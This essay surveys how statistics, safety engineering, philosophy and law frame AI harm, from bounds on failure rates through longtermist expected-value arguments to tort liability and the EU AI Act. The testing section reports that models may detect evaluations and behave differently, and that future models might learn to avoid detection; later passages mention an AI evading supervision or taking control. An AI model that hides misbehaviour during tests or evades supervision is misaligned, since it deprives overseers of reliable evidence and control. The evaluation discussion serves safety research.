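Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *f*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that statisticians have had bounds of this kind since 1934.

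A limit of 0.3% on the failure rate still allows many failures when people use a model on a large scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends comparing models before release by their expected number of failures, which is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. At a rate of 0.3%, 10 million uses would lead to about 30,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but 1,000 trials without a failure are too few to rule out 30,000. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

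Tests reveal much more about frequent harms than about rare catastrophes. If a hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women, a test on 1,000 qualified women will find about 100 wrong rejections and put the rate between roughly 8% and 12%. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 99.9% chance of missing it. This helps explain why researchers who work on catastrophic risk rely on arguments and indirect evidence, and people used to measuring error rates may find these weak.

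The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that each one adds new information. Both assumptions can fail when a model detects that it is being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a model responds to signs of a test by adopting a single strategy, every result reflects that strategy, and more trials cannot reveal anything beyond it. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

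Researchers can learn more from a limited number of trials by counting near misses as well as harms. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a stricter scoring rule that flags borderline answers raises the rate of the event under study, sometimes enough to make finding no events informative. But the result then concerns borderline answers, and someone has to argue that they are related to the harm.

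Testers can also use the results so far to decide when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next input causes a failure unlike any already seen. Testers keep drawing inputs and updating the bound, and release the system once the bound falls below a threshold they chose in advance. The method limits the risk of stopping too early, but the inputs must come from one fixed distribution, so it offers no protection if customers later use the system for something new.

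A third approach divides a rare event into more common steps. Suppose an agent could cause a disaster only by finding a security flaw, then exploiting it, then hiding the evidence, and that each step succeeds once in 100 attempts after the previous one has succeeded. The full sequence would happen once in a million attempts, but testers can start trials from each intermediate point and estimate the probability of every step with a few thousand runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* traces this technique, called multilevel splitting, to work published in 1951. The technique works only if the testers have identified the steps correctly, and their estimate excludes disasters that happen in any other way.

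### What measurement leaves out

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers often draw the boundary of the system in the wrong place, an error they call the framing trap. A risk score like COMPAS goes to a judge, who may follow it, ignore it, or follow it more often for some defendants than for others. Suppose a tool gives Black and white defendants the same false positive rate of 20%. If judges overrule half the false positives for white defendants but only a tenth for Black defendants, the rates at which people wrongly lose their freedom become 10% for white defendants and 18% for Black defendants. The designers' guarantee of equal rates then holds only for the scores, not for the court's decisions.

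A related mistake, the portability trap, comes from programmers' reasonable preference for reusable code. They take a method for predicting loan defaults and use it to predict crime or poor performance at work. But the assumptions about people and institutions that made the method fair in one setting may be false in another, even if both settings are courts.

An engineer could reply that these are arguments for measuring more. Researchers can record judges' decisions and calculate error rates for the court as a whole, and Selbst and colleagues recommend widening the boundary to include people and institutions. Their objection to formal definitions is harder to answer. People argue about what fairness requires, and they change their minds through elections, court cases and campaigns. A programmer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that argument, often without telling anyone.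 Roytburg and Miller describe the opposite complaint from engineers, that calls for justice or inclusivity can be too vague to guide a model's design or training. Both complaints seem right to me as descriptions of real work, and neither shows that the other side has misunderstood the harm.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the categories of the 2016 paper with real failures. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman in Arizona after its software failed to identify her. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review how their drivers behaved but rarely used it, so the system did not simply lack supervision, as it at first appears. Federal investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time, but investigators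 found that he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits.

Their third case concerns IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from getting patient records, so they trained the system on medical guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, and doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response. Four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. The centre ended the project before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

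Raji and Dobbe conclude that such failures come from interactions between technology, users and organisations, and rarely from a technical malfunction alone. Three selected cases cannot show how often this is true. The technical faults also mattered, because a car that had recognised the pedestrian might have stopped. But an engineer who looked only at the model would have missed several ways to prevent the deaths, including closer supervision of test drivers and a better check on whether the Tesla driver was paying attention.

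### Safety engineering and risk models

Some branches of engineering have included people and organisations in their analyses for decades. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, which studies how accidents arise in systems that depend on software. The field's best-known author, Nancy Leveson, distinguishes reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, whereas safety depends on how all the components, people and surroundings work together.

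High reliability is not enough to make a system safe, and it is not always necessary. High accuracy in a facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe infers that nobody can call an AI model safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction. The distinction is sound, but I think the conclusion goes too far for policy. One model may end up in thousands of products, and its developer cannot analyse every setting before release. If the model readily helps people build weapons, that is a good reason to fix it whatever the setting. Tests of models remain useful as long as people treat them as evidence about one component of a larger system.

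Risk modelling uses that evidence in a larger calculation. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into building scenarios, which trace each step from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating their likelihood and severity. Analysts can use a fault tree to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They can also work forwards from the failure of each component, or use Leveson's method to look for unsafe interactions even when every component works.

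Suppose that in a given year criminals have a 10% chance of getting around a model's safeguards. If they succeed, they have a 5% chance of turning its help into a working attack, and a working attack has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, or an expected five deaths a year. If the last of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected number ranges from 0.5 to 50. The steps may also depend on each other. Criminals skilled enough to defeat the safeguards are probably better than average at building the attack, so analysts who estimate each step for an average group will underestimate the expected deaths.

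A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge would inform only part of this calculation. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at such scores, which are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". The score leaves out who the attackers are, whom they would target, and what obstacles they would face.

Severity is harder to compare when harms differ in kind. The same method might predict 20,000 unfair rejections a year from a hiring system, but it gives no way to weigh those rejections against deaths. The UK's National Risk Register plots pandemics, cyber attacks and other threats on one chart by likelihood and impact. Officials can put such different harms on a shared scale by judging how much each kind of impact matters, but people who reject those judgements will also reject the ranking.

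Multiplying probability by harm can also hide a difference that many people care about, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events deemed unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet offer such strong guarantees, because they train their models instead of specifying the internal workings by hand. Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits chosen beforehand. Those limits would be set through democratic debate, since engineers cannot calculate how many deaths or unfair rejections a society should accept.

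## How philosophy frames AI harm

How many deaths or unfair rejections a society should accept is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about the answer. Some wrote the best-known arguments for prioritising existential risk, and others wrote detailed objections. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contains essays by both supporters and critics. Its editors include Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote a leading defence of longtermism, and David Thorstad, who has published criticisms of it. Philosophers therefore argue about near-term and long-term AI risk with each other as well as with people in other disciplines.

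### Why extinction might come first

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much bigger difference between the two wars, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might have most of its history still to come.

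Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, develops this thought into an argument, which has six premises once we spell out the last:

1. A person's life usually has significant positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one.
2. If two lives are equally long and equally good, they have the same value whenever they take place, and whether or not the person exists yet.
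3. A very large number of people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each.
4. An existential catastrophe would destroy all or most of that future.
5. The seriousness of a risk depends on how many people it affects, how badly it affects them, and how probable it is.
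6. People can make such a catastrophe at least slightly less probable.

Given these premises, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives, since 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8. Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He limits it to people acting out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" and accepts that there are other moral ends. He adopts premises 1 and 2 as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and does not try to settle whether those theories are right.

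Besides extinction, his category includes futures such as one in which machines without consciousness replace people, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Deciding which futures are bad enough to include requires a value judgement. A permanent racial tyranny enforced by AI would presumably qualify, although its victims would describe the harm in the terms of AI ethics.

### One calculation, two rankings

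Suppose a government can afford either a rescue programme that would certainly save 100,000 living people or a research programme that would cut the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved by the research programme is that reduction multiplied by the number of people at stake.

| Who counts | Lives saved by the research, in expectation | Better programme |
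|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 8,000 | Rescue |
| 100 billion people, present and future | 100,000 | Neither |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future people | 10 billion | Research |

Two officials could agree on every fact and probability here and still choose differently, because the ranking depends on which people they count. The ranking changes long before the number of people counted reaches 10^16. At 10 billion lives a century, the people alive now and those of the next nine centuries or so total 100 billion. An official who gives equal weight to everyone who would live in the next 2,000 years should therefore prefer the research, provided that humanity would otherwise last that long.

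### Longtermism with a budget

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They define the far future as everything from about a century after a decision. Their claim covers the decisions they consider most important, such as how a society spends money that could go to any cause and which career a person chooses.

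Greaves and MacAskill use anti-malaria bednets as their benchmark for near-term good. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of protecting the future, under three estimates of how many people it will contain. The lowest estimate is for a future in which humanity never leaves the Earth and no computer is ever conscious.

| Lives saved per $100, in expectation | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
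|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

To get the AI figures, they assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Spending $1 billion would therefore reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and spending $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. Multiplying the reduction for $100 by 10^14 people gives 100 lives.

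On the most cautious estimate of the future's size, AI safety work is the only one of the three options that does more good than bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves, and the 1% figure is their own estimate. They made it when the one major foundation focused on the subject spent under $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on protecting the future.

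### People who may never exist

According to person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so none of them is worse off. The deaths of 8 billion living people would still be terrible, but the 10^16 future people would not count, so the rescue programme would be the better choice.

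Greaves and MacAskill reply that some AI catastrophes would leave a large population alive. A dictator might use AI to make his regime permanent, or a machine that had taken control might run a vast civilisation of conscious machines. Preventing either outcome would make future lives better without changing whether there are any. Different individuals would probably exist in each future, and some strict person-affecting views treat populations with different members as incomparable. But climate policy also affects who is born, so anyone who disregards people whose existence depends on our choices will struggle to explain why governments should fight climate change. The reply is convincing for permanent tyranny, but it does not justify counting the 10^16 lives as a reason to prevent extinction.

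Counting only living people can weigh against caution about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this person-affecting view and asks when launching superintelligence would be worthwhile. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the resulting medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

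When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Häggström called the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom has not retracted that earlier argument, since he left the analysis that includes future generations for another time. But someone who counts only people alive today need not focus only on present-day AI, and may even want to speed up development of the technology that longtermists fear.

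### Tiny probabilities

Expected value calculations can favour gambles with a tiny chance of success. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 will die. Philosophers call a willingness to accept every such gamble fanaticism, and Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

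They answer with a chain of gambles devised by Beckstead and Thomas. The chain starts with saving 1,000 lives for certain, then offers a 99.9% chance of saving a million, a 99.8% chance of saving a billion, and so on. Each step gives up a little probability for a much larger gain. Anyone who accepts every step ends up with a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Refusing that gamble means turning down an arbitrarily large gain at some step because it is slightly less likely, which also seems unreasonable.

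A simpler reply is that the probabilities in AI policy may not be that small. People wear seat belts to guard against risks of about one in a million, roughly the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. The government's research programme reduces risk by the same amount, and the reduction of one in 100,000 that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to $1 billion of AI spending is ten times larger. At the same rate, one donor's gift of $10,000 would reduce the risk by only one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that their case is less clear for individuals. Fanaticism is therefore a better objection to telling individuals how to give than to a government programme. For the programme, the more pressing doubt is whether the one in 100,000 figure is anywhere near correct.

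### Not knowing which way an action points

Trivial choices can have huge unforeseen effects. A trip to the shops may delay a stranger, change when a child is conceived, and so alter who is alive in 300 years. We have no reason to expect these effects to be better if we go than if we stay at home, so they plausibly cancel out in an expected value calculation.

Cluelessness is harder to dismiss when there are reasons on both sides. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without knowing that supporting early science mattered more. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can only act on the possibilities we know about, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also work out how pessimistic a critic's assumptions must be to favor bednets over AI safety. If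 there will be 10^14 future people, the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call these assumptions together unreasonable but accept that others will disagree.

Those three numbers all concern the size of the effect, but a more serious doubt is whether the effect is good or bad. Suppose safety research makes AI products more reliable, which attracts investment and brings dangerous systems sooner. Say the government's programme has a 51% chance of lowering extinction risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10^16 future people, it still saves 200 million lives in expectation. If we swap the two percentages, it loses 200 million. A large future multiplies harm as much as benefit, so the case for a particular project can depend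 on a small difference in probability that nobody knows how to measure. Longtermists can fund research into which projects help, as Greaves and MacAskill suggest, but somebody still has to judge that research by the same uncertain standards.

### When high risk weakens the case

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that extinction often deserves less attention the likelier it is, although the opposite seems obvious. His argument does not reject expected value or the interests of future people.

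In his simplest model, every century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, we get *v* for this one, *v*(1 − *r*) in expectation for the next, *v*(1 − *r*)² for the one after, and so on, which adds up to *v*/*r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth five centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and a thousand if it is 0.1%.

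To apply this to the government's choice, suppose *v* is 10 billion lives. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected number of future lives is 50 billion, and cutting extinction risk by one in a million saves 50,000 of them. The rescue programme saves twice as many. If the risk is 0.1%, the same cut saves 10 million lives, far more than the rescue. The two programmes save the same number of lives when the risk is 10%. A pessimist who expects every century to be as dangerous as this one should therefore choose the rescue, even if she cares about future people as much as present ones.

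Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Thorstad compares two people who have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and one for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy her time. In his model, if a 20% risk per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of one century. He finds little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety, since the technologies that make this century dangerous will probably keep improving.

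Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself make humanity safe by managing every other risk. This omission is important because *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to him, treats superintelligence as a transition that humanity either survives or doesn't, unlike nuclear war, which can happen in any year. The reply puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%. Even 5% of 10^16 people is enough for the research programme to save 500 million lives in expectation.

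The reply shows that Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is too simple for AI, but the 5% figure is a subjective judgement, as its author says. The case for prioritising existential risks then depends on AI being dangerous now and protective later, and there is little evidence that it will become protective. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of reducing these risks well below leading estimates, perhaps enough to threaten the case for prioritising them.

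### Rights against the total

Both sides so far have added up benefits and disagreed about the inputs, but other philosophers object to the adding itself. Suppose, using Bostrom's figures for superintelligence, that a company could give 3% of living people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, the same as in a gamble where everyone together faces a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of 1,400 more years. Bostrom's argument concerns the shared gamble, but adding up life-years gives no way to distinguish it from mass murder for the benefit of a few. Rights theorists object to the killing because they hold that the 97% have a right not to be killed to extend other people's lives.

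Rights of this kind limit what people may do to achieve a better overall outcome. An AI company may not fund safety research by selling patients' medical records without their consent, even if the research would save more people than the sale harms. The duty also depends on who is doing the wrong. A philanthropist who funds research on future models instead of audits of hiring software fails to correct a wrong, while a company that makes the same choice about its own hiring model continues to commit one.

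Greaves and MacAskill try to make their conclusion acceptable to people who believe in rights. They argue that we ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint is involved and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They deny that this permits atrocities, partly because a similar long-term benefit is almost always available by other means. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make constraints and personal freedoms insignificant. He also sees plausible grounds for denying that longtermism about value leads to longtermism about duty, because the actions in question change who will exist.

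Some philosophers go further and refuse to add up small benefits across people. T. M. Scanlon imagined a worker trapped in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him only by interrupting a World Cup match, and Scanlon thought they should do so however many people were watching. The government's two programmes can also be compared one person at a time. The rescue saves each of the 100,000 from certain death, while the other programme improves each of the 8 billion people's chance of survival by one in a million. On this view, the rescue should take priority, even if 10^16 more people had equally small claims.

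Greaves and MacAskill answer that this argument proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet may well have had a duty to fight. They concede that their examples do not involve abandoning identified people who need rescue. Bednets and audits don't usually save identified people either, so the concession may apply to fewer near-term projects than it first appears to.

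### Discrimination when nothing is lost overall

Suppose a hiring model rejects 400 qualified women because of their sex, and 400 equally qualified men get the jobs. The men need the work as much as the women did, the employers do just as well, and nobody ever finds out. Judged only by total well-being, this outcome is no worse than if the women had been hired.

Relational accounts of justice explain why compensation does not undo some wrongs. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that equality is about whether people relate as equals or as superiors and inferiors, and not only about how much each person has. Employers who use a hiring system biased against women treat them as lesser candidates, and compensating the women later or giving somebody else an equal benefit does not change that. These accounts also make sense of complaints about automated decisions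 that nobody will explain or reconsider. An applicant who cannot challenge a decision is subject to another's power, even if the decision was correct.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that discrimination nearly always does harm in practice. Rejected applicants lose income and confidence, employers miss good staff, and one popular model can repeat the same mistake at thousands of companies. Some consequentialists also give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Anyone who doubts that AI safety spending has much effect could rank hiring audits first on consequentialist grounds alone. A longtermist might also support these audits if biased systems could entrench today's prejudices for centuries.

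Rights theorists have reasons to fear extinction that don't depend on counting the unborn. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from human-level AI at 5%. If that is roughly right, developers who build it would expose each living person to something like a 5% chance of death without asking them. Each person would have a serious complaint, even without adding up the harms to everyone else. But every driver imposes some risk on pedestrians, so nobody can have a right against all risk. A rights theorist must say how much risk is too much, and to apply that threshold she needs the same uncertain probabilities as the longtermist.

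A relational theorist can object that a few companies are deciding the fate of everyone else. Bostrom lists further reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on total welfare, including a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. He also quotes Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. These reasons do not show that preventing extinction should take priority over everything else, but they make it hard to dismiss the concern as peculiar to utilitarianism.

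### Facts, probabilities and values

Little of this debate is about facts. Auditors can count how many women a hiring model rejects, and historians may one day establish whether safety research sped up AI development. Philosophers on both sides could accept those findings and still disagree.

Much of the debate concerns probabilities that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, the chance that research backfires, and the chance that the danger will pass. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes how Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the usual procedure by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. Bostrom adds that a very low estimate is only as good as the analysis behind it. Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance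 that the calculation is badly wrong and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. Estimates of how much a safety programme achieves should be treated with the same humility.

Philosophers are disagreeing about values when they dispute whether unborn people count, whether benefits to different people add up, and whether enough total good can override a right. The dispute over fanaticism is of a further kind, because two people can agree on the odds and on the worth of every life and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-trillion gamble is rational.

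Philosophers on all sides can state each other's premises accurately, so their framings pass the translation test. Person-affecting theorists and longtermists may share a scale, because both can add up years of life and differ only over whose years to include. Rights theorists and relational theorists often reject that scale. They can still rank particular cases, as Scanlon did with the worker and the football match, but a better estimate of the number of future people would not persuade them to measure a wrong in years of life.

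## How law frames AI harm

Courts regularly set a price on wrongs, although many rights theorists deny that a wrong has one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

A claim for damages generally requires a legally protected interest, a party responsible for injuring it, proof that this party's conduct caused the injury, and a remedy that a court can order. Bindl had a right to the protection of his data, and the Commission was responsible for the transfer that caused the injury and could pay damages. People can suffer serious losses without having a claim. A café that loses its customers to a better café next door has no remedy, because the law does not protect its interest in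 keeping them.

These conditions suit an injury that one party does to another. When bias is spread thinly over thousands of decisions, claimants often cannot prove causation, and extinction would leave nobody to receive a remedy.

### Bias that shows only in the totals

If hiring software rejects 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 equally qualified female applicants, bias accounts for about 100 of the women's rejections. But a rejected woman cannot show that hers was one of them. On these figures alone, the chance that it was is one in three, and a US civil court normally has to find a claim more likely true than false. All 300 women could therefore lose on causation, even if the company admits the bias.

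US employment law partly avoids this problem by letting claimants challenge a practice for its disparate impact, meaning an unjustified disadvantage to a group. To do so, they need figures for the whole group, but an applicant usually sees only her own rejection.

Some victims of AI harm see even less of what happened to them. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software used predicted medical costs to estimate patients' needs. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. This cut the number of Black patients it picked by more than half. The patients it passed over had not applied for anything, so they had no refusal to contest.

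It can also be unclear whom to sue when one company builds a hiring tool and another uses it. Kaminski reports that US regulators hold the employer responsible under disability law, while the developer answers to a different agency, and only in some circumstances. Expert witnesses add to the cost of a case that may be worth little to any one claimant.

Other AI harms fit the four conditions well. For example, some employers test applicants with computer games that a blind person cannot play. If a blind applicant could do the job with reasonable accommodations, screening her out is unlawful, and she knows who did it and why.

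### Suing before the catastrophe

Extinction easily meets the first condition, because the law protects life. It might meet the next two if one company's model had clearly caused it. But nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. Before the event, a claimant would have no injury to show. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* lists harms that have not yet "vested" among the challenges for liability. Courts can sometimes forbid a threatened harm, but they usually want evidence that it is likely to happen soon.

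A smaller catastrophe raises much the same problem. If an AI system killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, its developer would owe $10 trillion. A company worth $500 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid that, so it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion accident than a $500 billion one.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using tort law, under which people sue those who injure them, to address catastrophic AI risk. When an AI system causes an accident small enough to compensate, the court would also make the developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked, through punitive damages added to the compensation.

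Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. The defect behind this risk also has a 1% chance of causing a minor accident that victims can sue over. For the developer to face the full $100 million in expectation, the punitive damages after a minor accident must be $10 billion, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. In general, the required damages equal the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the probability of the minor accident.

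A company worth $500 billion can pay $10 billion. But if the same calculation covers the death of all 8 billion people, the punitive damages rise to $80 trillion, and the developer is bankrupt again. The scheme therefore works best for catastrophes well short of extinction, or for extinction risks much smaller than 1 in 100,000. The court would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and philosophers and engineers disagree about that probability.

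US law would have to change first. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his article, claimants must currently prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages. He prefers strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines a framework that also includes compulsory insurance, which would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

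Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the basic problem that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. That is a good reason to want liability, but the punitive damages Weil proposes depend on a small accident happening first. A developer whose system fails only once, catastrophically, never pays them, whereas regulators can at least demand tests before release.

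Liability could also encourage the wrong precautions. Developers might prevent the minor accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk, and everyone else would lose the warning those accidents provide. One answer, in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, is to set punitive damages according to how much preventing the minor accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A developer would then pay much more if its model hurt someone while evading supervision than if it gave bad cooking advice. This would improve the incentive, but courts would have to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

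Weil writes that most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that the catastrophic risk is real or that legislators would adopt the proposals. The doubts about measurement apply even if both are true.

### Rights for individuals, duties for systems

Kaminski observes that US and EU lawmakers have turned towards risk regulation, which requires companies to look for dangers in a system and reduce them, usually before anyone is hurt. Rights-based law lets an individual demand, for example, equal treatment, an explanation or compensation. A legislature can use both, as the EU did in its General Data Protection Regulation.

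Risk regulation handles bias that is spread thinly across many people better than lawsuits do. If biased software rejects 100 more women than it should, an auditor can find the excess by comparing rejection rates, without identifying which women were wrongly rejected, and can have the software corrected for everyone. The auditor also does not need to wait for a victim who can afford a lawyer.

Kaminski thinks there are good reasons to use some risk regulation, but she warns that it comes with "policy baggage". It works best on harms that are easy to count, can disguise political choices as technical ones, and rarely compensates anyone. Regulators also usually assume that people will use the technology, and then try to fix it. For example, the researchers who found the bias in the health software recommended changing what it predicts rather than ending its use. Another system, NarxCare, searches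 prescription records for signs of opioid abuse. Researchers found that the patients it marked as "doctor-shoppers" often had cancer and had to see several specialists. Kaminski notes that few people seriously propose abolishing such monitoring, even though it might not work.

The public has more influence under some kinds of risk regulation than others. Kaminski distinguishes four kinds: the heavily quantitative assessments that US agencies developed from the 1960s to the 1980s, the public scrutiny that US environmental law requires, a British approach that directs inspectors towards the biggest risks, and companies' internal risk management under voluntary standards. A company using the last approach may never have to show its reasoning to the people affected.

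### Putting a number on a right

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the language of risk to protect rights. Article 3(2) defines risk much as safety engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity. But the harms the Act covers include violations of fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, free expression and a fair trial, as well as harms to health and safety. The Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit, and leaves most others alone.

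Legal scholars have questioned whether anyone can measure a risk to a fundamental right. The European Commission said in its impact assessment that effects on these rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues think that quantification and rights can be reconciled, but they find that each part of the definition has several possible meanings.

A chatbot's provider can call a harm very unlikely by measuring its probability per conversation, even if the harm is almost certain to happen to someone within a year. A provider could also estimate the probability from harms it has already observed. This would reward it for collecting little data, since a provider that had observed no harms would estimate a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking". Providers have an incentive to do it because Article 6(3) lets them exempt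 a system from the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead of pricing them. Judges already do something similar when they decide that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. But a ranking is not enough to calculate risk as probability multiplied by severity. Suppose system A has a 30% chance of a medium harm and system B a 10% chance of a high one. If medium scores 2 and high scores 3, A is riskier, at 0.6 against 0.3. If medium scores 10 and high scores 100, B is riskier, at 10 against 3. Both scales put the harms in the same order, so somebody has to choose how far apart the scores are. Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political.

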